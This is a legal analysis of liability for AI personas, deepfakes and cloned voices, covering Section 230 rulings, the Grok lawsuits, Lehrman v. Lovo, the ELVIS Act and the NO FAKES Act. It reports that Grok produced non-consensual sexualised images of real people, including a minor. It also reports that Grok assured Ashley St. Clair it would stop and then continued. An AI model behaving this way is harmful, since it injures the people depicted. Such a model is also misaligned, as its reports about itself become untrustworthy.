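In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites with stolen pictures of its models. The Ninth Circuit read "intellectual property" in Section 230's exception to mean federal intellectual property, such as copyright and trademarks. It reasoned that states define these rights very differently, and that websites would lose much of the protection Congress intended if they had to comply with the strictest state's law. The right of publicity comes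 from state law, so the exception did not apply.

The Third Circuit disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a New York shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television newsreader, without her knowledge, and the picture later appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. Two of the three judges held that the exception includes state law and that Pennsylvania's right of publicity qualifies. The word "federal" doesn't appear in the exception, although Congress used it elsewhere in the same section. The third judge would have followed the Ninth Circuit.

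The majority has the better reading of the text, while *CCBill* deals more realistically with a website that operates in every state at once.

Suppose Ilse sues only over her persona's public page, which shows her name, the press photograph and a description, all supplied by the fan. A federal judge in Los Angeles would have to follow *CCBill* and would probably dismiss her publicity claim under Section 230. If the case were in Philadelphia and Pennsylvania law applied, the federal judge would have to follow *Hepp* and reject the Section 230 defence to the same claim.

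In Philadelphia, she would still have to prove under Pennsylvania's statute that her name or likeness has commercial value and that the defendant used it for a commercial or advertising purpose. The platform could raise a free speech defense or argue, as Facebook did in *Cross*, that only the user had used her name. The exception would not help her with a defamation claim. It would do almost nothing for the dental receptionist, whose name has no commercial value.

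Courts in Philadelphia and California may also differ on whether Section 230 protects a platform when it promotes a persona. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting a dangerous challenge, were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. If a platform emailed users to recommend "Ilse", a judge in Philadelphia might treat the recommendation as the platform's own act. Seeborg's decision in *Suddeth* suggests the opposite result in California.

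Courts elsewhere have also divided. In 2008 a federal judge in New Hampshire allowed a woman's publicity claim over a fake sexual profile on an adult dating site, but dismissed her other privacy claims. In 2023 a judge in New York decided that the state's statute protects privacy and isn't an intellectual-property law, so a New York celebrity might lose even under the Third Circuit's reading.

Companies that own fictional characters can bring federal copyright and trademark claims, and Section 230 is no defence to those anywhere in the country. In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, and Section 230 would not have protected Character.AI from a copyright claim. A celebrity can sometimes use federal law too, by claiming that a persona falsely suggests her endorsement, but she must show a likelihood of confusion, which a clear parody label might prevent.

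Ilse can sue in Philadelphia only if the court there has authority over the company. Hepp's claims against Reddit and the image site Imgur failed because the companies' connections with Pennsylvania were too weak. If Ilse has an account with the platform, its terms may also require her to sue in California. Defendants care about location too. xAI has tried to move a lawsuit over Grok's sexualised images from California to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

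Character.AI's bankruptcy may change which precedent governs publicity claims by people who appear on its service. The company is based in California, but *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* places its bankruptcy case in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. *Hepp* would therefore govern any publicity claim that the bankruptcy court decided.

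## Grok and the sexualised images of Ashley St. Clair and others

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs to make real people appear undressed and posted the results on X, the social network that xAI also owned. xAI had less of an excuse than a company whose user-made persona flirts with a stranger, because that company can blame the user who wrote the persona's instructions.

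Grok has its own account on X. Users could tag it in a reply to someone's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Only paying subscribers could use this feature until xAI opened it to all users on 24 December 2025, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Berger Montague filed for one of the women depicted. CTV News' *Musk's Grok created 3 million sexualized images, research says* lists requests such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* (2026) cites a theory from the detection company Copyleaks that adult performers started the trend by asking for pictures of themselves. Other users then made the same requests about people who had not agreed.

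xAI had some warning. In August 2025 it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode, and a reporter who asked for Taylor Swift, without mentioning nudity, got topless videos of her. Musk treated the bikini trend as a joke. He had Grok put his own head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini and commented "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

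On 8 January xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, and Grok began sending everyone else a link to the subscription page. About a week later, X announced it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. According to the complaint, this made no difference in the United States. Nolan reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex* (2026) that the nonprofit AI Forensics could still get sexualised images from Grok's website and separate image generator.

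### How many images Grok made

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made just over 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in that period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the public figures in the images included Taylor Swift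 and Selena Gomez, whom Meta's personas had also imitated.

The two estimates differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the campaign group counted men, women and children. The group's period was two days longer, but its total was only about 200,000 images higher, and children made up less than 1% of its sexualised images, so neither factor explains much of the gap. The rest presumably comes from images of men and from the Times' more cautious approach. The complaint quotes both percentages directly after the nine-day total, which is slightly misleading, because 65% of 4.4 million is about 2.9 million.

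According to heise online's *Analyses*, both teams sampled images that Grok had published, so pictures that people made privately are missing. They also counted images rather than people. Some of the people depicted had requested their own pictures, and others appeared in dozens of images, so the number of possible claimants is unknown.

### The difference from a hosted persona

The fan who made Ilse Marrow's persona chose whom to imitate, wrote a description and left the character online for strangers to use. A Grok user supplied a few words and a photograph, often one that the person depicted had posted herself. xAI made the model, ran the account that published the picture and owned the network it appeared on. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED, but the lawsuits still use the old name.

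xAI would therefore find it harder than a persona site to argue under Section 230 that the material came from somebody else. It could still say that the user had the idea and chose the victim. A Toronto lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes* (2026) thinks the argument that a company merely hosts content "is falling apart", though the courts have yet to decide that for Grok.

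Publication also made the harm easier to discover. Vanniall would never have known about a stranger's private role-play with Meta's assistant, but the women on X could find Grok's pictures of them in public posts. Anyone else could find and copy the pictures too.

### Ashley St. Clair's complaint

Ashley St. Clair is a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children. Around 4 January 2026 she found that Grok had altered a photograph of her and two friends. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk's xAI* quotes the user's request from her complaint: "@grok please we need bikinis on these three broads."

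St. Clair told Grok publicly that she did not consent, and it replied that it would not alter her images again without her permission. According to her complaint, it then made many more altered images of her at users' requests, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14. Another put St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas. She reported pictures to X, which emailed her that it had found no violation. Much of the material stayed online for more than seven days.

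St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. Her nine claims included negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and defects in Grok's design and manufacture. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) also lists defective marketing and unjust enrichment, a claim that xAI profited unfairly at her expense.

For the design claim, Baldocchi explains, New York law requires her to prove that Grok was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. A tool that undresses strangers in photos seems to have little use, but xAI could ask the jury to consider image editing as a whole, which has many harmless uses.

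Grok's assurance to St. Clair may also help her. Cecilia Barnes could sue Yahoo because one of its executives had promised to deal with the fake profiles of her. Grok's assurance was at least as specific, but it came from a chatbot, not an employee, and a court would have to decide whether that can commit the company. When the woman in the California case complained to Grok, it replied that it could not generate or edit images. xAI could use that answer to argue that nobody should rely on what Grok says about itself, although this would be awkward to argue because the company describes Grok as "truth-seeking".

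### The California class action

The woman in that case, who is suing as Jane Doe, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove the picture and took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She missed about five hours of work and was not paid for them.

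Doe wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in such pictures without consent, because few people would sue a company of xAI's size over five hours' pay. Her original complaint, filed on 23 January, contains eleven claims.

The complaint alleges that Grok was defectively designed because it lacked safeguards to ensure consent, made the pictures, published them, and could not delete its own posts when the person depicted complained. It also alleges that OpenAI and Google use safer designs, filtering sexual material out of their training data and checking finished images before users see them. By contrast, xAI told Grok in its published instructions that, apart from a few listed policies, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content".

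xAI's own restrictions in January also suggest that a safer design was possible. Federal evidence rules would not let Doe use those later changes to prove that Grok was defective, but she could mention them if xAI denied that it could have built Grok differently.

Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* supports only part of this claim. The missing consent check and delete function are features of the app, while a sexual picture is closer to the "ideas or expressions" that she put outside product liability. Product liability is also a difficult fit because Doe alleges distress, harm to her reputation and lost time, not physical injury.

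Doe alternatively claims a manufacturing defect, which normally means that a product differs from what its maker intended, like a cracked bottle. This claim is hard to reconcile with her main argument that xAI deliberately built Grok to make sexual content.

To prove **negligence**, Doe has to show that xAI owed her a duty of care. In *Garcia* the injured person was a user, but Doe argues that xAI owes a duty to anyone whose photograph Grok alters. She has a good argument, because xAI could easily foresee the harm once users were making such requests in public. Doe also alleges that in July 2025, shortly before the "spicy" mode appeared, a senior employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team.

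**Public nuisance** is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a public road. Doe argues that the public has a right to be free of sexual deepfakes, because Grok could alter anyone's photograph. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has also called xAI a public nuisance, according to Newsday. If the claim succeeded, a judge could order xAI to end the nuisance for everyone, including people who never sued. But control over one's own image looks more like a private right that each person holds separately, and a judge may not want to treat injuries to millions of individuals as a public nuisance.

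Doe brings right of publicity claims under both common law and section 3344. Most private people struggle to show that a company gained anything from their identity, but xAI was charging for the tool. Doe argues that the two weeks of free access served as a free trial. After 8 January, Grok answered requests to undress women by advertising a subscription. Plans that included Grok cost between $8 and $300 a month.

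Still, xAI was selling the ability to alter anybody's picture, so Doe may not be able to show that it used her face in particular to sell subscriptions. The users in *Fraley* had a simpler case because Facebook put them in the advertisements. If a court accepted Doe's theory, the $750 minimum under section 3344 would matter far more than it would for Swift, because a class of 100,000 people could claim $75 million.

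**Defamation.** Doe says the picture falsely implied that she had posed for it. Nothing on it marked it as AI-made, and she feared that her employer might see it. xAI can answer that Grok's account posted it in response to a request, so anyone who read the exchange would know it was fake. That defence doesn't cover copies that people saved and shared. Some jurors may also doubt that a bikini picture would damage anyone's reputation, so the people Grok put in explicit poses have a stronger claim than Doe.

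Doe's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress avoids one objection that defeated Megan Garcia's, because Grok's pictures showed Doe herself. She must still prove intent or recklessness. St. Clair has better evidence of this, since Grok continued after she objected. Doe also brings two privacy claims and one under California's unfair competition law, through which she seeks xAI's revenue from the pictures.

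Three more people have joined the lawsuit. One is a man who posted a shirtless photograph and found two altered versions the next day. Another, who is not alleged to be an X user, says that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those pictures on X, so her case is closer to that of a private persona than to Doe's. She can still argue that xAI built a dangerous tool and that its model made the pictures, but not that xAI published them.

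A separate class action over sexual images of minors also alleges defective design and public nuisance. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have added Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The case could help clarify the legal duties of a model provider when someone else publishes the image.

### xAI's defences and the move to Texas

xAI has so far fought mostly about where the cases should be heard. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas. On the day St. Clair sued in New York, xAI sued her in Texas for breaking those terms and demanded $75,000, according to CNN. St. Clair replies that the terms don't apply, because she is suing over pictures of her and not over her own use of X. In April 2026 she asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", Law360's *X.AI LLC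 et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports. xAI was still defending it in August.

xAI also had St. Clair's own lawsuit moved from state to federal court. In January the federal judge denied her request for an immediate order against the company and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). By July she had lost the argument over the transfer and was asking a federal appeals court to intervene. Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the New York court refused to delay the move, because she had not shown that her request to the appeals court was likely to succeed. That decision concerned the location of the case, not whether xAI had wronged her.

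xAI asked to transfer the California lawsuit, arguing that the three plaintiffs with X accounts had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and then kept using the site. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future changes. xAI also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused both requests in September 2026, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He had already let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because he found their fears of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

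No judge appears to have ruled on the merits of either case. The disputes over where the cases should be heard still matter to the people depicted, because someone with an X account may have to sue in the company's preferred court over a picture she never requested. A person who never joined X has no agreement with the company about where to sue.

xAI is also fighting a Minnesota law against nudification tools, which a federal judge has twice refused to block, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Its clearest argument about who should answer for Grok's pictures comes from a lawsuit that it brought itself.

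### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, who was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Maruf's *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (2026) reports that xAI accuses him of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into explicit ones. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* (2026) quotes xAI's allegation that Harwood opened accounts under false identities and kept changing his prompts after Grok refused them. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes the company's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

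If the allegations are true, Harwood deserves most of the blame for those pictures. But xAI's account of him doesn't fit what happened to St. Clair. Grok put her and her friends in bikinis when a user asked, and he didn't have to trick it. Tech Brew makes a similar comparison with Microsoft, which in 2024 sued a group that had allegedly stolen access keys and hacked its image generator, but nothing suggests that Harwood hacked Grok.

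xAI's terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". They also contain an indemnity clause, which requires users to cover the company's losses and legal fees from any claim related to their use of Grok or to what it generates for them. xAI wants Harwood to pay if his alleged victims sue the company.

The clause can't stop those victims from suing xAI, because they never agreed to it. It only lets xAI try to recover the money afterwards, in this case from a 67-year-old man who may go to prison. Recovering the cost of claims over the January pictures this way would mean identifying and suing a very large number of users, many of whom could not pay.

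xAI would also have to prove that each user had accepted its terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose, Beth Labson Freeman, ruled in a privacy case that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen did not display the terms clearly enough to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). The ruling does not bind the Texas court, and Harwood may have seen different screens, but he could make the same argument.

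The clause's wording could also limit what xAI can recover from Harwood. Since 1987, Texas courts have refused to make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract expressly requires it. The clause that xAI quotes covers "any and all claims" but does not mention xAI's own negligence. If Texas law applies and a jury found that xAI had negligently released an unsafe tool, Harwood might not have to cover the costs arising from that negligence.

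Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users should be liable for what they do with a platform's tools. He still objects to this lawsuit because xAI built and promoted the feature and now wants a user to pay for some of the consequences. His objection is fair, but users who deliberately sexualise real people should still be held responsible even if a company made it easy. The indemnity clause is a poor way to divide that responsibility because xAI wrote it and the person depicted had no say in it.

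A persona site could put the same clause in its terms. If Ilse won damages over an explicit message, the site could demand the money from the fan, even though its own model wrote the message and its filter failed to block it. If the fan were fifteen, he could probably cancel the contract, because most American states let minors do so.

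## Lehrman v. Lovo, the ELVIS Act and the sellers of cloned voices

xAI blames its users for choosing whom Grok undressed. Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, that sells computer-generated narration, could not blame its customers for two of its voices, because its own staff had obtained the recordings.

The trial judge, J. Paul Oetken (2025), sets out the allegations in *Opinion and Order*. In October 2019 a stranger called "tomlsg" hired Linnea Sage, a New York voice actor, through the freelancing website Fiverr. When she asked what the recordings were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. He paid her $400. The following May, another anonymous account hired Paul Lehrman, also a New York voice actor, for what it called internal academic research. At Lehrman's request, the client guaranteed that it would not use the scripts for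 anything else, and it paid him $1,200. Lovo's lawyers later identified this client as a Lovo employee, and the actors allege that "tomlsg" was one of the company's founders.

In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast partly narrated by an artificial voice that sounded identical to Lehrman's. Lovo was selling the voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and a copy of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". According to the actors, Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, and customers may have used it in hundreds of thousands of projects. Lovo replied that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices, which the actors dispute.

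The plaintiffs sued in May 2024. In July 2025 Oetken, a federal judge in Manhattan, decided which of their claims could proceed. Like Judge Conway in *Garcia*, he had to assume the allegations were true.

### The claims that survived

The actors' most important claim relied on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. They had to show that Lovo used their voices in New York for advertising or trade without their written consent. They did not have to show that they were famous or that Lovo knew it lacked permission.

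Oetken rejected Lovo's main argument that the older sections must exclude replicas of living people because New York had added a rule about digital replicas of dead people in 2021. New York's highest court had decided in 2018, in a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video-game character, that a computer-generated image could count as someone's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention living people again. Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait".

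Using invented names did not help Lovo either. New York courts often dismiss claims over a fictional character who merely resembles a real person, but Lovo had allegedly copied the actors' voices in full. It had also boasted that its copies were "practically indistinguishable" from the originals, which made it hard to argue that nobody would recognise the voices. By the same reasoning, a persona that speaks in Ilse Marrow's cloned voice would still be using her voice even if it were called "Stella".

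Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. The limit is one year from first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material well over a year before the suit. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought this might apply to software that keeps producing new sentences in the same voice. A talking persona does that too, so someone who discovers one late may still be able to sue in New York.

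Lovo did not raise a free-speech defence, so the ruling doesn't help answer whether one would protect Meta's celebrity bots, which would probably be the main question in a lawsuit over them.

The actors' consumer-protection claims survived because Lovo had promised paying subscribers full commercial rights to whatever they generated. Oetken found this promise misleading, since a subscriber who used the voices commercially could also be liable to the actors under sections 50 and 51. Lehrman and Sage weren't customers, but they could sue as competitors who had lost work to Lovo.

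Their contract claims also survived. Oetken decided that the Fiverr messages could form a binding written agreement even though Lovo's staff had used aliases. Most people depicted by a persona have no such agreement, so they could not bring this claim.

### The claims that failed

The actors argued under federal trademark law that the clones falsely suggested a connection between Lovo and the two of them. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes serve as a kind of trademark, and that its owner need not be a celebrity. But a trademark identifies who supplied a product, while Lehrman's and Sage's voices were largely the product itself. He compared the voices with photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar. Ruth's daughters lost a case over those photographs in 1990 because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. Oetken also worried that a broader rule would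 let an actor sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them.

A celebrity would have a better chance with a false endorsement claim, but the calendar case shows that fame alone isn't enough. A company could also argue that Ilse's voice is simply the content of her persona.

The actors also accused Lovo of false advertising under federal law. That claim failed because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones, and its false promise of commercial rights did not concern the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of the product. New York's consumer law has no such limit, so the same promise could support the state claim.

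Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it, and the federal statute permits new recordings that "imitate or simulate" the sounds of an old one. Oetken therefore dismissed the copyright claims over the clones' output and a claim that Lovo had helped its customers infringe. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of part of her original recording in a presentation to investors and on YouTube.

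Oetken dismissed the claim over AI training because the actors never explained in their complaint what training was, but he allowed them to try again. He also dismissed their fraud claim, partly because it repeated the contract claim, and several other claims that New York's publicity statute displaces.

Copyright would be little help to Ilse. A fan who uploads 15 seconds of a radio interview copies a recording, but the broadcaster probably owns it.

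### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo moved to dismiss the complaint's training claim. According to the case timeline in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *lerhman v lovo*, the two sides had until 5 May 2026 to finish gathering facts. Oetken was due to hear Lovo's motion on 16 June.

Lovo told him on 27 May, in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), that it had filed under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate can't include much for the actors, who were suing on behalf of every voice actor whose voice Lovo had copied without permission.

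The actors may therefore never get a final judgment, and no appeals court has reviewed Oetken's reading of New York law. The halt protects Lovo but not its customers, so the actors could in principle sue businesses that used the Kyle Snow voice in advertisements, but the one-year limit for suing has presumably expired for most of those uses.

David Greene, a former host on the American network NPR, is suing Google over an AI voice in its research tool, NotebookLM. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss the case early, as Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Here too, the claim is about a voice the company itself offers, not one a customer uploaded.

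### When a customer uploads the voice

Lovo found the actors, cloned their voices, and named, advertised and charged for the clones. Its customers supplied only the words. The case is therefore a good guide to the responsibility of a company that offers its own catalogue of voices, but a weaker guide for the usual user-made persona.

Suppose Ilse's fan cuts a clip from an interview and uploads it to a persona site, which sends it to a specialist voice company. That company's model generates every sentence the persona speaks. Ilse could argue under New York law that the voice company uses her voice each time, much as Lovo allegedly kept producing new clips of Lehrman.

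Ilse would have more trouble showing that the company used her voice for advertising or trade. Lovo had used Lehrman's voice in tutorials and promotional articles, and included it in its paid subscription. The company in Ilse's case sells the ability to copy anyone's voice, and may never have heard of her. Jane Doe has the same problem with xAI's subscriptions. Ilse's claim against the persona site would be stronger if the site promoted her persona to attract users. The fan, who earns nothing, is probably not using her voice for trade.

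The musicians' lawsuit against Suno may clarify how much the customer's choice matters. *Your voice is not a genre*, a newsletter article by The Tokyo Ticker (2026), reports that a federal judge has let the case continue. The musicians complain that users can type an artist's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. As with a persona, the user chooses whom to imitate and the company's model produces the imitation.

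A persona site that buys ready-made voices would be in the same position as Lovo's subscribers. If it gave one of its characters the "Kyle Snow" voice, Lehrman could sue the site even though it had paid for the voice and believed Lovo's promise. The site could try to recover its losses from Lovo, but it would recover little from a bankrupt company.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed the first well-known state law aimed at cloned voices. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024 and added voice to the state's existing protection of names, photographs and likenesses. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Because the definition covers only sounds, a text-only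 persona does not use Ilse's voice.

The ELVIS Act makes people liable in three ways. The first, which is close to the traditional right of publicity, covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's identity in advertising or fundraising without consent.

The second provision matters more for personas. It covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it. It does not require advertising or profit, and the law firm WSGR notes that even non-commercial deepfakes could lead to liability. Ilse's fan knows that she never agreed, so he could be liable for a public persona with her cloned voice. The platform could be liable too once it knows, for instance because Ilse has complained. Neither would be liable under this provision for a persona that only its creator can use.

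The third covers anyone who makes available software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The provider must also know that the individual did not authorise this.

The act has exceptions for news, comment, satire and parody, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. Another exception allows films and other audiovisual works to portray a person as themselves, unless the work is meant to pass for an authentic recording and succeeds. A voice-only chat has no images, so that exception probably doesn't cover it.

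Under the ELVIS Act, a record company can sue on behalf of a musician who has an exclusive recording contract with it, which would help a singer who can't afford a lawsuit. Violating the act is also a misdemeanour with a sentence of up to eleven months and 29 days, according to Alston Privacy, a law-firm blog.

### Three products under the tool provision

WSGR points out that it is unclear how courts will interpret "primary purpose or function." The proposed NO FAKES Act contains a similar provision.

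A general speech model is the easiest product to classify. It reads text aloud in stock voices and may be able to copy a new voice from a short sample. Its main function is to produce speech, so it should fall outside the provision even if some customers use it to imitate singers. A claimant could respond that most customers use it for imitation, but she would need the company's records to prove that.

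Lawsuits against the makers of such models tend to concern the recordings the companies collected. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) describes a suit that accuses Nvidia of violating an Illinois biometric data law by taking voiceprints from public recordings. Google and Meta have asked judges to dismiss similar suits by audiobook narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). These plaintiffs object to how the companies developed their products, so they don't need to find a persona that sounds like them.

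A cloning service with a consent check is harder to classify, because it exists to copy real people's voices but lets the customer choose whose. If "a particular, identifiable individual" means one known person, the provision covers a model built to sound like Ilse but not a service that can copy anybody. If it means any individual a customer might pick, the provision covers the service too. The first reading fits the text better, because the provision applies only if the seller knows that "the individual" did not agree, and the seller can hardly know that about someone whose voice no customer has uploaded yet. But this reading exempts many of the services that make unauthorised cloning easy.

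Even on the broader reading, the consent check may protect the service by showing that it did not know. Some checks are only a box the customer ticks to confirm having the right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports examined six cloning products in 2025 and found that four, including Lovo's, relied on this kind of assurance. A stricter service makes the speaker read a sentence aloud on the spot and compares it with the uploaded sample, a test Ilse's fan would struggle to pass without her.

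Lehrman and Sage's case shows a weakness in the stricter test. They had made the recordings willingly, and if Lovo had asked them to read one more sentence, their voices would have matched, even though they had not agreed to have their voices copied and sold. A useful check would therefore have the speaker state what the clone is for and have the service keep that statement.

The tool provision also gives companies an incentive not to investigate, because a company that learns less may find it easier to deny that it knew. A judge might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But in the act's rule about media that carry unlawful advertisements, the legislature extended liability to those who "reasonably should have known", and it did not use those words for tools.

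A site that lists celebrity voices has the weakest position. Each celebrity's voice model exists to produce one identifiable person's voice, and the site knows whether it has that person's permission. The site could argue that a court should judge it as a whole, but that would help only if most of its voices were invented or licensed. Lovo cautioned customers against using cloned voices to imitate celebrities, but a similar warning wouldn't be much use here because it would contradict the site's own menu. If users had trained and uploaded the voices, the site might have a better defence under Section 230.

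Lovo's own catalogue would be a difficult case under Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Lovo sold a copy of Lehrman's voice under the invented name Kyle Snow, and most listeners would not have known whose voice it was, though Lehrman's colleagues did recognise it. Lovo could also argue that it believed it had permission, but its promises on Fiverr would make that hard to accept.

### Replica laws in California and New York

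The newer replica laws in California and New York have a narrower purpose. Since January 2025, both states have restricted contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

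That rule came too late for Lehrman and Sage, but it addresses part of Lovo's defence. Lovo argued that Fiverr's standard terms allowed it to use the recordings as it did. Those terms let a buyer use a voice-over for almost any purpose except commercials, and do not describe a replica. The same defence would probably fail if a company based it on similar wording in a new contract.

The other rules concern the dead. A California law passed in 2024 requires anyone using a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film, a similar work or a sound recording to get consent from whoever holds the celebrity's rights. New York's 2021 rule, section 50-f, also covers digital replicas of dead people. Neither state designed its rule for someone like Jennifer Crecente. California's applies only if the person's identity had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death, and a similar condition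 in Texas would obstruct her parents.

None of these laws deals with a living person who never signed anything and whose voice a stranger has uploaded, and none regulates the company that sells the cloning tool. In New York, Ilse would have to rely on the statute that Oetken applied to Lovo.

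## The NO FAKES Act applied to chatbot personas

Ilse Marrow's rights over her cloned voice currently depend on which state's law applies. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would give everyone a federal right to authorise realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance.

Senators released a draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, and a subcommittee heard six witnesses on it in April 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). The version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026). Six days later, the bill went to the full Senate with an amendment that replaced its entire text.

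The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains the amended text. The text never mentions chatbots, and no court has interpreted it, so any application to a persona is an inference from the wording.

### Three versions of Ilse

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. It must take the form of a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person did not actually appear, or one that materially alters the character of a real appearance.

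The fan's original persona has Ilse's name, a flirty description and a press photograph. Its messages are text, so they contain neither her voice nor her appearance. The photograph shows her, but it is neither computer-generated nor altered. The persona therefore contains no digital replica, and Ilse would have no claim under the bill even if it told thousands of strangers that it was really her.

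Suppose the fan swaps the photograph for a lifelike portrait made by an image model. The portrait is a replica, and so is any realistic picture of Ilse that the persona sends, but a cartoon of her is not. The bill would still not cover the typed conversation, so the fan could respond to a complaint by putting the press photograph back and leaving the rest of the persona unchanged.

If a user gives a persona a real person's cloned voice, every spoken reply is a digital replica. The bill would then cover a flirtatious sentence spoken in that voice, even though it doesn't cover the same sentence as text.

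The bill's failure to cover text-only personas matters most to private people. A chatbot that gives out a woman's home address, as one of James Florence's could, is dangerous no matter how unrealistic it looks or sounds. The bill also would not help the dental receptionist impersonated by a persona that propositions strangers, unless the persona had a generated picture or a cloned voice.

Leaving text out of the bill is defensible because novelists, satirists and fans have always invented dialogue for real people, and a property right in someone's way of talking would restrict much ordinary writing. A rule against software that claims to be a named living person would be much narrower, but the bill doesn't contain one. The bill leaves existing state-law claims over text in place because it displaces state law only where a digital replica is involved.

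### Is a persona a product?

The bill creates two forms of liability. The more familiar one applies to anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public. Creating a replica isn't enough, although *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry group, warns that anyone who creates one without permission could be sued. A persona with Ilse's voice that only the fan can use would probably be lawful under the bill.

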